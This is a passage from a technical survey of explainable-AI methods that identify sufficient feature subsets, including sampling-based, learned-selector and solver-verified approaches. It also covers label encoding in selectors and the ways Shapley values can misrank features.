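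The choice of context can change which subsets count as explanations. Suppose we explain the approval under $A \cdot B$ by taking other applicants' records and overwriting some features with the approved applicant's values. If the records come from all applicants, high income alone leads to approval half the time, so it passes a threshold of 0.5. If they come only from rejected applicants, high income alone leads to approval a third of the time, and only subsets containing both $A$ and $B$ pass.

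Replacement values also matter in text. One network wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. It also classified the standard unknown-word token as positive, so Watson and colleagues replaced words with "plate" instead. LENS then found that "read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient. Anchors, which uses random replacement words, returned a rule with only two words.

LENS can also draw its samples from a causal model, so that changing one feature changes those it influences. In one example, a 23-year-old was refused a loan, and the changes LENS listed without a causal model included having a highly skilled job or taking a shorter loan. When it used a causal model, the list included being 24, because age affected other features in the assumed diagram. The threshold in this example was zero, so LENS could list a change however unlikely it was to lead to approval.

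In a test on 100 applicants from a German credit dataset, Anchors' rule fell short of the threshold $\tau = 0.9$ for 14 applicants, and LENS never did. But Anchors was set to allow a 10% risk of error, and at that rate 14 failures in 100 could easily occur by chance. LENS subsets also had higher sufficiency than the same number of SHAP's top features, which was almost guaranteed because LENS, unlike SHAP, searches for sufficiency.

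The number of candidate subsets doubles with each added feature, so LENS suits inputs with few features. Watson and colleagues respond that long explanations are hard to understand anyway. In a spam test, they reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and subject line.

### Training one network to choose and another to predict

Anchors, Sufficient Input Subsets and LENS run a new search for every prediction. A learned selector is a neural network trained in advance to choose features for a new input in one pass.

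L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced, takes a model, unlabelled data and a fixed number $k$ of features to select. It seeks the $k$ features that share the most mutual information with the model's output, meaning that they reduce our uncertainty about it the most. Calculating this directly is infeasible, so L2X trains a second network, the predictor $q$, to guess the model's output from the selected features. The two networks together maximise

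$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_y P_m(y \mid X)\,\log q(y \mid \tilde X_S)\Bigr],$$

where $P_m(y \mid X)$ is the model's probability for class $y$, and $\tilde X_S$ is the input with all unselected features set to zero. No predictor can do better on average than the true distribution of the output given the selected features. The objective is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from a constant.

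Gradient-based training needs small changes in the selector to cause small changes in the objective, but a feature is either selected or not. During training, L2X therefore multiplies features by random weights that are mostly close to 0 or 1. To explain a prediction, it takes the $k$ features that the selector scores highest.

INVASE, from Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, lets the number of features vary between inputs. Its selector gives each feature a probability of selection, and a random draw decides which ones the predictor sees. The objective is

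$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(Y \mid \tilde X_S) - \lambda |S|\bigr],$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected feature. The selector learns by trial and error which choices help the predictor. A third network predicts from all the features and provides a baseline for judging each choice, which makes training less noisy without changing the best solution.

Because the predictor trains on masked inputs, it can learn how the hidden features depend on the visible ones. These methods therefore aim at the conditional rule, even though they replace the hidden features with zeros. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the predictor has learned the true conditional distribution and the explained model is accurate.

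On the lending data, $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ are equally informative, whichever of the four equivalent formulas the bank uses. A selector limited to two features may show every applicant the same pair, or show $\{A, B\}$ to some and $\{A, C\}$ to others.

### Choices that encode the answer

A selector can also use this freedom to pass the answer to the predictor. Suppose it shows only $C$ for every approved applicant and nothing for every rejected one. The predictor learns that a visible feature means approval and is then always right, although $C = 1$ alone implies only a 50% chance of approval. This code uses an average of 1/4 of a feature per applicant. Subsets whose values determine the decision need two features for an approval and one for a rejection, or 1.25 on average, so INVASE's penalty favours the code.

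Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that this is a general problem with training the two networks together. If the inputs determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty never selects more than one feature. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while giving the predictor only one of the 784 pixels. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in its choice of pixel.

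In a subtler version, the selector hides features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be the best guide if it is normal. A selector can show the predictor the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the selector can leave troponin out of the explanation.

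The remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets $R$ that include each feature with probability 1/2. The selector then has to work with that predictor:

$$\text{predictor: } \max_q\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(Y \mid \tilde X_R)\bigr], \qquad \text{selector: } \max_S\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q(Y \mid \tilde X_S) - \lambda|S|\bigr].$$

The predictor is never trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code. Given only $C = 1$, it assigns approval a probability of 1/2. REAL-X still scores $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ equally.

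Jethani and colleagues used the same kind of training to build a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which predicts the class from the features that any method selects. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's pixels barely helped a predictor that didn't know the code, since guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time. The comparison favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in the same way as the evaluator. Three simulated datasets in which the relevant features are known give more independent evidence. In each, one feature decided which others affected the outcome. REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. But REAL-X selected more irrelevant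 features than INVASE.

### Random replacements instead of a fixed mask

REAL-X's predictor has to cope with every possible subset, which is hard when there are many features. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, return to training both networks together but remove the fixed mask that makes codes easy to read. Their selector gives each feature a weight $m_j$ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

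$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\hat x_j,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is a random draw from that feature's values in the data. The training objective penalises large weights only lightly at first and more heavily later, so that the networks learn to predict before they learn to be brief.

Suppose the sign of one feature decides which other features matter. If hidden features are set to zero, the selector can hide this feature whenever it is positive, and the predictor learns to treat a zero as a positive value. The feature is then missing from half of the explanations. In simulations, INVASE identified such a feature about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X had medians of 100%. Hide&Seek took 5 seconds to train and explain 10,000 inputs, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

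Ellinson and colleagues argue that codes would be impossible if the replacements came from the conditional distribution, but Hide&Seek draws each replacement independently because that is easier. If $B$ and $C$ are exact copies, the predictor could detect from a mismatch between them that one has been replaced. In Ellinson and colleagues' simulations, correlations of up to 0.9 caused no such leak, and Hide&Seek still identified the deciding feature over 99% of the time.

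Correlation caused more trouble in a test with real features. The researchers used records of 30,000 credit card holders, including bills and payments from consecutive months, and generated the outcomes from known formulas. In the last three designs, the card holder's age determined which of two formulas applied. The table gives the F1 score, which is 100 when a method selects all the right features and no others.

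| Formula for the outcome | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Sum of four squares | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Sum of four other functions | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Product or squares, by age | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Product or other functions, by age | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Squares or other functions, by age | 71 | 62 | 52 |

In the designs that depended on age, 28% to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were wrong, compared with 3% to 4% when the features were independent. But the test counts last month's bill as wrong if the formula uses this month's, even when the two are nearly interchangeable as predictors. Such a substitution may barely worsen the selector's objective.

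### Spurious features in learned rationales

A selector that can't use codes can still choose spurious features. In the husky and wolf photographs, for instance, snow predicts the label well, so the objective would reward selecting it. Selecting snow may be a correct explanation when the target is an existing model's output. But many selectors for text are trained on the true labels, and their predictor is the model that people will use, so the selector's preference for a spurious feature is a flaw in that model. Researchers call this approach rationalization and the selected text a rationale.

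*Invariant Rationalization* (2020) tries to prevent this with data from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites. It assumes that the real causes of a label predict it equally well everywhere, while spurious features do not. A rationale $Z$ should therefore satisfy

$$H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label $Y$, and $E$ is the environment. Once we know the rationale, learning where an example came from should not help.

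*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) describes training a selector alongside two predictors. One predictor receives only the rationale, and the other also receives the environment. The selector is trained to keep the first predictor's error low and to minimise the gap between the two predictors' errors.

For example, suppose a selector may show one of two features, and labels are balanced in two equally large environments. The true cause matches the label 80% of the time in both. A spurious feature matches it 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other, for an average of 85%. An ordinary selector picks the spurious feature because it leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the label, compared with 0.72 for the cause. Also knowing the environment would reduce the 0.61 to 0.55 but leave the 0.72 unchanged. If the penalty is proportional to this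 reduction, the selector switches to the cause once the penalty's weight exceeds about 1.8.

The method fails if the spurious feature is equally reliable in every environment, because then it has no gap either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a version of this for a setting in which environments differ only in how the label shifts the spurious features. If that shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies a related training method for text classifiers, therefore builds its environments by varying the strength of the spurious correlations. This is hard to do without knowing which features are spurious. Environments also can't separate $B$ from $C$ if the bank copied the column in all of them.

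### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that a selector can introduce a spurious correlation into data that had none. For example, full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews. But if the selector happens to pick them more often from positive reviews, they become a sign of a positive review in the text the predictor sees. The predictor learns this correlation, which rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews even more often. This is label encoding again, but here it can begin by accident.

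To demonstrate the problem, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little real evidence.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause. The first predictor did poorly on new reviews, so it may have memorised fragments instead of learning a correlation that the selector created. The second wasn't trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much information they contain.

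Their remedy adds an attacker, a third network that selects text from each review to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews. The predictor is then trained to classify the selector's text correctly and to give both classes equal probability on the attacker's text. It learns to ignore meaningless cues, so selecting them no longer helps.

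The attacker might also pick genuine praise from a negative review, which would teach the predictor to doubt real evidence. Liu and colleagues show that the harm is limited. Even if praise were as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, the predictor would average the selector's target of 1 with the attacker's target of 1/2, and so would still predict "positive" with 75% probability when given praise.

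The remedy reduced the attacker's success rate in fooling the predictor from a large majority of cases to about 50%. It also increased the overlap between the selected words and those that people had marked as the reasons for each rating. The F1 score for this overlap rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points across all nine comparisons on beer reviews, though each comparison used only one random seed. The largest gain was from 48.8 to 57.8, so even the improved selector's choices often differed from the words people had marked.

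## Finding subsets with logical guarantees

A method that tests a feature subset on samples can miss an input that changes the prediction. A logic solver can prove that no such input exists, even among inputs that sampling would never produce, but it needs the model's formula or weights. LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors only need to run the model.

### How a solver proves that a subset is sufficient

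A counterexample to a subset $S$ is an allowed input that matches $x$ on $S$ but gets a different prediction. $S$ is sufficient if it has no counterexample. To check this, we write the conditions for a counterexample as constraints and give them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that none exist. To test $\{A, B\}$ for the lending model $A \cdot B$, the constraints are $A = 1$, $B = 1$ and $A \cdot B = 0$. They contradict each other, so $\{A, B\}$ is sufficient. To test $\{A\}$, we drop $B = 1$, and the solver returns the counterexample $A = 1$, $B = 0$.

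*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys the solvers that suit different models. SAT solvers handle yes-or-no variables, SMT solvers add arithmetic, and MILP solvers handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a random forest, yes-or-no constraints can describe the paths through the trees and the majority vote. Boosted trees add up scores instead of counting votes, so the solver must check whether another class could get a higher total.

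Solvers for neural networks, called verifiers, usually work with ranges of values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three inputs. For the input $(0, 1, 1)$, the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, we fix both at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One neuron computes $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the whole network gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. Class 2 therefore scores higher whatever the first input is, so the subset is sufficient.

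These ranges can be wider than necessary, because the calculation ignores how the neurons vary together. If the ranges of two classes overlap, the subset may still be sufficient, and the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Treating these two cases separately gives tighter ranges for each. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so users usually set a time limit, after which the verifier returns "unknown".

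### The deletion loop

A solver only checks subsets, so we also need a way to propose them. The standard procedure is a loop:

1. Fix every feature at its value in $x$.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver whether any allowed input now changes the prediction.
3. If one does, fix the feature again. If not, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

The loop takes one query per feature, and its result is always minimal. The loop keeps a feature only if freeing it allows a counterexample. Freed features stay free, so that counterexample would still apply if the kept feature were freed at the end.

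The loop may not return a smallest subset, however. The orchid from the earlier example had two minimal subsets, {fragrant, sympodial} and {leaves, large flowers, sympodial}. If the loop frees fragrance first, the other three features still guarantee the answer, but it can't free any of them, so it returns all three. If it frees leaves and then large flowers first, it returns only {fragrant, sympodial}.

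The order also determines which of two redundant features stays in the explanation. Suppose we allow only loan applicants with $B = C$. If the loop frees $B$ first, the fixed value $C = 1$ still forces $B$ to be 1, so $B$ stays free. Freeing $C$ as well would allow the rejected applicant $(1, 0, 0)$, so the loop fixes $C$ again and returns $\{A, C\}$. If it tests $C$ first, it returns $\{A, B\}$. The loop drops whichever copy it tests first, even if the formula uses that one. A company that chooses the order could therefore keep a sensitive attribute out of its explanations by testing it before a harmless-looking copy.

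Finding a smallest sufficient subset requires a different search, based on the fact that every sufficient subset shares a feature with every contrastive subset. We start with the empty set, which fails for the orchid. Suppose the counterexample shows that {sympodial} is contrastive. We then try {sympodial}, and its failure might show that {fragrant, leaves} is also contrastive. The next candidate must share a feature with both, so we try {fragrant, sympodial}, which passes. Each candidate is a smallest set that shares a feature with every contrastive subset found so far, so the first one to pass is a smallest sufficient subset. But the search may need exponentially many rounds.

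### How hard the search is for different models

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) brings together results for linear models, decision trees and neural networks. Other work has found tree ensembles similarly hard. In the table, "fast" means the time grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is fast in every case if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, though particular cases may still be quick.

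| Model | Check one subset | Find a minimal subset | Find a smallest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble or neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard even if every check were instant |

Linear models are easy because each feature affects the score separately. Suppose an applicant's score is 4.5 points above the approval threshold, and changing the four features to their worst values would lower it by 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A set of features can safely vary if the drops add up to at most 4.5 points. If the loop tries features from the smallest drop to the largest, it frees those with drops of 1 and 2 points and returns the other two. If it starts with the largest drop, it can free only that feature and returns the other three. Both results are minimal, but going from smallest to largest always gives a smallest subset,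 because no other order frees more features.

For a decision tree, a program can check whether a subset is sufficient by looking at every leaf that an input with the fixed values could reach. The subset is sufficient if all these leaves have the same prediction. The deletion loop is therefore fast, but a smallest subset is hard to find because there may be exponentially many subsets to compare.

An input to a tree ensemble reaches one leaf in every tree, so a hundred trees with eight leaves each have $8^{100}$ combinations of leaves, although many are impossible because their conditions conflict. Neural networks have a similar problem, because each ReLU unit can be on or off.

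### Subsets for a whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz also studied subsets that are sufficient for every prediction a model makes. If all inputs are allowed, there is exactly one minimal subset of this kind, so deleting features in any order leads to the same result. It consists of every feature that can change the output by itself for at least one input. The remaining features can all vary at once without changing the output, because changing them one at a time never changes it.

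As a result, the smallest whole-model subset of a decision tree is fast to find, although the smallest subset for a single prediction is not. For a neural network, one verifier query per feature is enough to find the smallest whole-model subset. For a linear model, the smallest subset for a single prediction is fast to find, but the smallest whole-model subset is not, because deciding whether a feature ever matters requires checking whether the other features can bring the score close enough to the threshold. This is as hard as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

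The minimal subset is guaranteed to be unique only if impossible inputs are allowed. If $B$ must equal $C$, then $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$ are both minimal subsets for the whole lending model. A subset that must be sufficient for every input also tends to include nearly all the features.

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues relax the requirement to an average: across all inputs, fixing the subset must preserve the prediction with an average probability of at least $\delta$. They prove that a minimal subset of this kind is fast to find in two situations where the same task for a single prediction is hard:

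- The model is a decision tree, and the average probability is fast to compute, as it is when the features are independent.
- The model is a neural network or tree ensemble, and the probabilities come from a fixed dataset instead of the whole population.

Fixing another feature never lowers the average, though it can lower the probability for one prediction. So if removing any single feature would bring the average below $\delta$, removing several would too. The method can therefore keep removing the feature whose removal lowers the average least, until any further removal would bring it below $\delta$. With 20 features, it evaluates at most 210 subsets.

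To evaluate a subset on a dataset, the method takes each row, finds all the rows with the same values on the subset, and counts how many of them get the same prediction. This works poorly for columns whose values rarely repeat. A customer number would pass the test by itself, because each row would match only itself. An exact account balance would be nearly as bad. Grouping the values into ranges would help, but the result would then depend on the ranges.

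Redundant features are a problem here too. When $\delta$ is below 1, a model can have exponentially many minimal whole-model subsets, so the order of deletion matters again. Bassan and colleagues also prove that, for a given dataset, adding one feature at a time gives a whole-model subset within a constant factor of the smallest size, while no such guarantee is possible for single predictions unless P = NP. But that proof assumes independent features, so it doesn't cover data with redundant ones.

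### Merging neurons to speed up the proof

An image has hundreds of pixels, and the deletion loop needs a verifier query for each. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the queries by merging neurons that behave alike, which produces a smaller network. For each class, this network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score, so any subset sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

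The reverse is not true, as the three-input example shows. When only the third input is fixed, merging all three hidden neurons gives 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't settle whether the third input is sufficient. The method then takes a counterexample from the merged network and tests it on the original. If the original's prediction changes, the feature must stay fixed. If not, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. Merging only two of the three neurons gives 8 to 22 for class 1 and 37 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, which proves that the third input is sufficient by itself.

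Bassan and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and traffic signs. The table gives average times to finish and the average number of pixels still in the subset when the researchers stopped both methods early.

| Images | Full network | With merging | Stopped after | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
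| Digits | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

If both methods finish, they return the same subset, so merging saves time but doesn't shorten the final explanation. A subset from an interrupted run is still sufficient, though it may not be minimal. Even with merging, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours on average.

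### Larger networks and unanswered queries

On larger networks, many queries time out. Methods usually then keep the feature being tested fixed, which is safe but can fill the explanation with pixels that don't matter. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) instead labels such a feature "unknown" and leaves it free during later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation contains the unknown features and those for which the verifier found a counterexample. Fixing all of these features provably preserves the prediction.

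Their program, FaVeX, also speeds up the loop in three ways. It first tries to free many features at once, and switches to single features when this stops working. It reuses the verifier's division of the previous query into cases. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to changing the prediction last time, altering only the newly freed features.

The table compares FaVeX with testing one feature at a time. "Allowed change" is how much each free pixel's value can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, both columns use the new treatment of unknown features.

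| Network | ReLU units | Images | Allowed change | Average subset | One at a time | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 pixels | 183 s | 21 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 pixels | 243 s | 48 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 pixels | 688 s | 30 s |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 pixels | 1,165 s | 613 s |
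| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 pixels | 7,980 s | 4,447 s |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 733 pixels | 6,869 s | 6,533 s |

The speed-up is large on the small networks but almost disappears in the last row. The figures for the seven-layer networks average only three images each. These networks have about 17 million parameters, and their developers trained them to be easy to verify. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the networks are still small by practical standards. The subsets are also too large to read as a list of reasons, since 457 pixels is more than half a digit image.

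On the largest network, leaving unknown features free helped more than the other improvements. Without this change, FaVeX took about four hours per digit image and found no counterexamples, so it couldn't show that any pixel was needed. With it, FaVeX took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels.

A counterexample doesn't prove that a feature is needed, however, because the counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown features. De Palma and colleagues illustrate their method on a network that classifies breast tumours from nine measurements. The usual approach returned the sixth, seventh and ninth measurements and proved that the eighth could vary. Their method labelled the seventh unknown and found a counterexample for the eighth, so it returned all four. This explanation wasn't minimal, because the eighth measurement could be dropped even though the method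 had marked it as important.

De Palma and colleagues also compared deletion orders. Theirs first deletes from the subset the pixels that, when varied alone, leave the predicted class with the largest guaranteed lead over its rivals. For traffic signs and the network with two layers of 50, this order gave subsets of 287 pixels on average, compared with 852 for an order from earlier work. The network and images were the same for both orders, so the size of an explanation doesn't measure how much of the image the network uses.

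### Smallest subsets for neural additive models

Some networks have a structure that makes smallest subsets practical. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

For a yes-or-no decision, the answer is yes if the total is at least 0. As in a linear model, each feature has its own maximum drop, which is how far its term can fall when the feature varies. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses these drops to find a smallest subset in two stages.

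The method first ranks the features by cost. Computing each cost exactly would be slow, so for each small network a verifier checks whether the output can fall below some value, and the method then halves the range of possible answers. It repeats this until the ranges for different features no longer overlap, at which point the ranking is certain. The queries for different features can run at the same time.

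A binary search then finds the point in the ranking where no more features can be freed. Each query tests the middle of the remaining list and rules out half of it. Thirty features take about five queries to the full model, compared with thirty for the deletion loop.

The table compares this method with the deletion loop on three datasets. The loop tried the features either in column order or in an order based on how sensitive the prediction was to each.

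| Data | Smallest subset | Loop, column order | Loop, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The breast cancer results show how much longer a minimal subset can be than a smallest one. On the credit data, a good feature order made the loop's subsets almost as short as the smallest ones. The new method was slower than the loop on the home-equity loans because ranking the features took more time than it saved.

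Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. This took only 5 to 7 seconds and gave shorter subsets, but only 31% of the subsets for the credit data and 25% for the home-equity loans were sufficient, because some dips in a feature's term fell between the test values. A reader could also miss such dips in a plot of the term, which is the usual way to interpret these models.

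### When impossible inputs lengthen the subset

A proof that a subset is sufficient holds only for the inputs it covers. If it covers every combination of values, redundant features can make the subset larger, even in an additive model. Suppose an applicant's score is 3.5 points above the threshold, and the worst income would lower the score by 3 points and the worst credit history by 4. Credit history is then sufficient by itself, because changing income alone can't bring the score below the threshold.

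Now suppose the bank stores the credit history in two identical columns and the model gives each half the weight. The applicant can then lose up to 3 points from income and 2 from each credit column. No single column is sufficient, because the other two could take away at least 4 points, so any explanation needs two columns, for example income and one credit column. The model still makes the same decision for every possible applicant, but income can now appear in the explanation. If we allow only inputs in which the credit columns match, fixing one credit column fixes both, and it is again sufficient by itself.

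### When a small neighbourhood weakens the claim

The verifier-based experiments avoid some of these impossible inputs by letting each free feature move only a short distance from its value in $x$. This makes proofs easier and subsets smaller, but the guarantee then covers only these small changes. For example, a subset of pixels may be sufficient when every other pixel can become slightly darker or lighter, but insufficient when someone replaces the background.

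In the extreme case, a network keeps its prediction under any small change to the whole image. The empty subset is then sufficient, although it doesn't explain the prediction. This is a practical concern because the seven-layer digit network was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2. De Palma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.25 in their explanations. With a limit of 0.2, their subsets would probably have been much smaller, for reasons unrelated to which pixels the network uses.

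A small neighbourhood can also hide a spurious correlation. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, dimming the snow slightly may not change its prediction, so the guarantee could hold for a subset without the snow. The neighbourhood can still include impossible inputs, because two copies of a column can change in opposite directions.

### Adding known constraints between features

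A more direct remedy is to give the solver the known constraints on which inputs are possible. Gorji and Rubin write these constraints as a logical formula $\kappa$ and replace the model $f$ with "$\kappa$ implies $f$", which existing solvers can handle unchanged. This formula is true for every impossible input, so such an input can never be a counterexample to a positive prediction.

Using "$\kappa$ and $f$", which might seem more natural, makes the explanations longer because it gives impossible inputs a negative prediction, so every impossible input becomes a potential counterexample. For the head-injury patient described earlier, it would have listed every feature in the data, including all the age groups the patient did not belong to, instead of three or four conditions.

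One of their examples is a company that decides which students to interview based on the courses they took. The university requires everyone to take probability or logic, and students must take probability before artificial intelligence. For a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic, an explanation that ignores these constraints lists all three facts. Taking the constraints into account removes probability from the explanation, because taking artificial intelligence already implies it.

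The order of deletion makes no difference here because the artificial intelligence column implies the probability column but not the reverse, so the loop can free only probability. When two columns are exact copies, each implies the other, and the loop keeps whichever it tests last.

People often don't have a complete list of constraints, so *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* learns them from the training data. It leaves out the column that the model predicts and, for each remaining feature, searches for short if-then rules that predict that feature and hold in every row. It limits the length and number of rules to keep the search manageable, since long rules and rules that apply to few rows hardly ever shorten an explanation.

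In a simplified version of the Adult census data, for example, everyone recorded as a husband is also recorded as married. One explanation of a model's high-income prediction for a man used his education, marital status, occupation and relationship. Marital status is unnecessary here because "husband" already implies "married". The data also support the rule that a married man is a husband, so the explanation could replace "husband" with "married" and "male". This would add sex, which the original explanation did not need. An auditor might read that as evidence of discrimination, although the model's prediction is the same for either sex when the four original features are fixed.

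As with RelShap, a learned rule may be a coincidence, and the proof will then not apply to anyone who breaks the rule. The method reports which rules each explanation used, so that someone who knows the subject can check them for such mistakes.

These constraints don't cover ordinary correlations either. If a high income makes a particular postcode unlikely but not impossible, one counterexample with that rare combination is enough to keep postcode in the explanation.

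## Whether Shapley scores misrank features

Minimal subsets are a way to check attribution scores, because a feature that guarantees a prediction by itself should presumably score higher than one that appears in no minimal subset. João Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have argued since 2023 that Shapley values can rank the second kind of feature above the first.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, set out to measure how closely the SHAP software matches exact Shapley values, using models simple enough to compute both. SHAP's scores and the exact values almost never ranked the features in the same order. The software's approximations could have explained this, but the exact values also looked wrong when they listed every minimal subset for each prediction. Some relevant features (those in at least one minimal subset)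 had exact values of zero, and some irrelevant features had nonzero values.

### A sufficient feature that scores zero

The smallest example, which Létoffé and colleagues work through, has two yes-or-no features. All four inputs are equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, for which the model returns 1. As long as $x_1$ stays at 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal subset and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average outputs are $v(\emptyset) = 3/4$, $v(1) = 1$, $v(2) = 5/4$ and $v(12) = 1$, so the Shapley values are

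$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(1 - \tfrac54\bigr) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\bigr) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The Shapley scores give all the credit to the irrelevant feature and none to the feature that guarantees the output. The two features are independent, so correlation is not the cause. The marginal and conditional rules give the same scores here, and none of the repairs for overlapping features would change them.

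*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) generalizes this example by replacing −1/2 with $1 - 6\alpha$ and 3/2 with $1 + 2\alpha$. The relevant feature then scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, the irrelevant feature scores 100, although the model still returns 1 for every input with $x_1 = 1$. Anyone who can change a model's outputs on other inputs can therefore change the scores for this input.

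### Yes-or-no models and continuous models

The two-feature example needs some outputs above the prediction and some below it, but a yes-or-no model that returns 1 has none above. If one feature is sufficient by itself, adding it to any set raises $v$ to 1, the maximum. No other feature can add more to the same set, so none can get a higher score.

Misrankings are still possible when a minimal subset has several features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur in yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many features. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) extends the criticism to features with more than two values and models with more than two classes, and reports first cases in publicly available classifiers.

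One function from Huang and Marques-Silva returns $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ otherwise. Suppose a lender likewise checks the domestic credit record of residents and the foreign record of everyone else. It rejects a resident whose domestic record is bad and whose foreign record is clean. The only minimal subset of features that guarantees this rejection consists of residency and the domestic record. If the three features are independent fair coin tosses, their Shapley values are −1/4 for residency, −3/8 for the domestic record and +1/8 for the foreign record. The foreign record gets a nonzero value even though the lender did not consult it for this applicant.

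The ranking is still sensible in that case, but it depends on the population. If 90% of domestic records and 10% of foreign records are clean, the scores become −0.05, −0.675 and +0.225, so the foreign record now outranks residency in absolute value.

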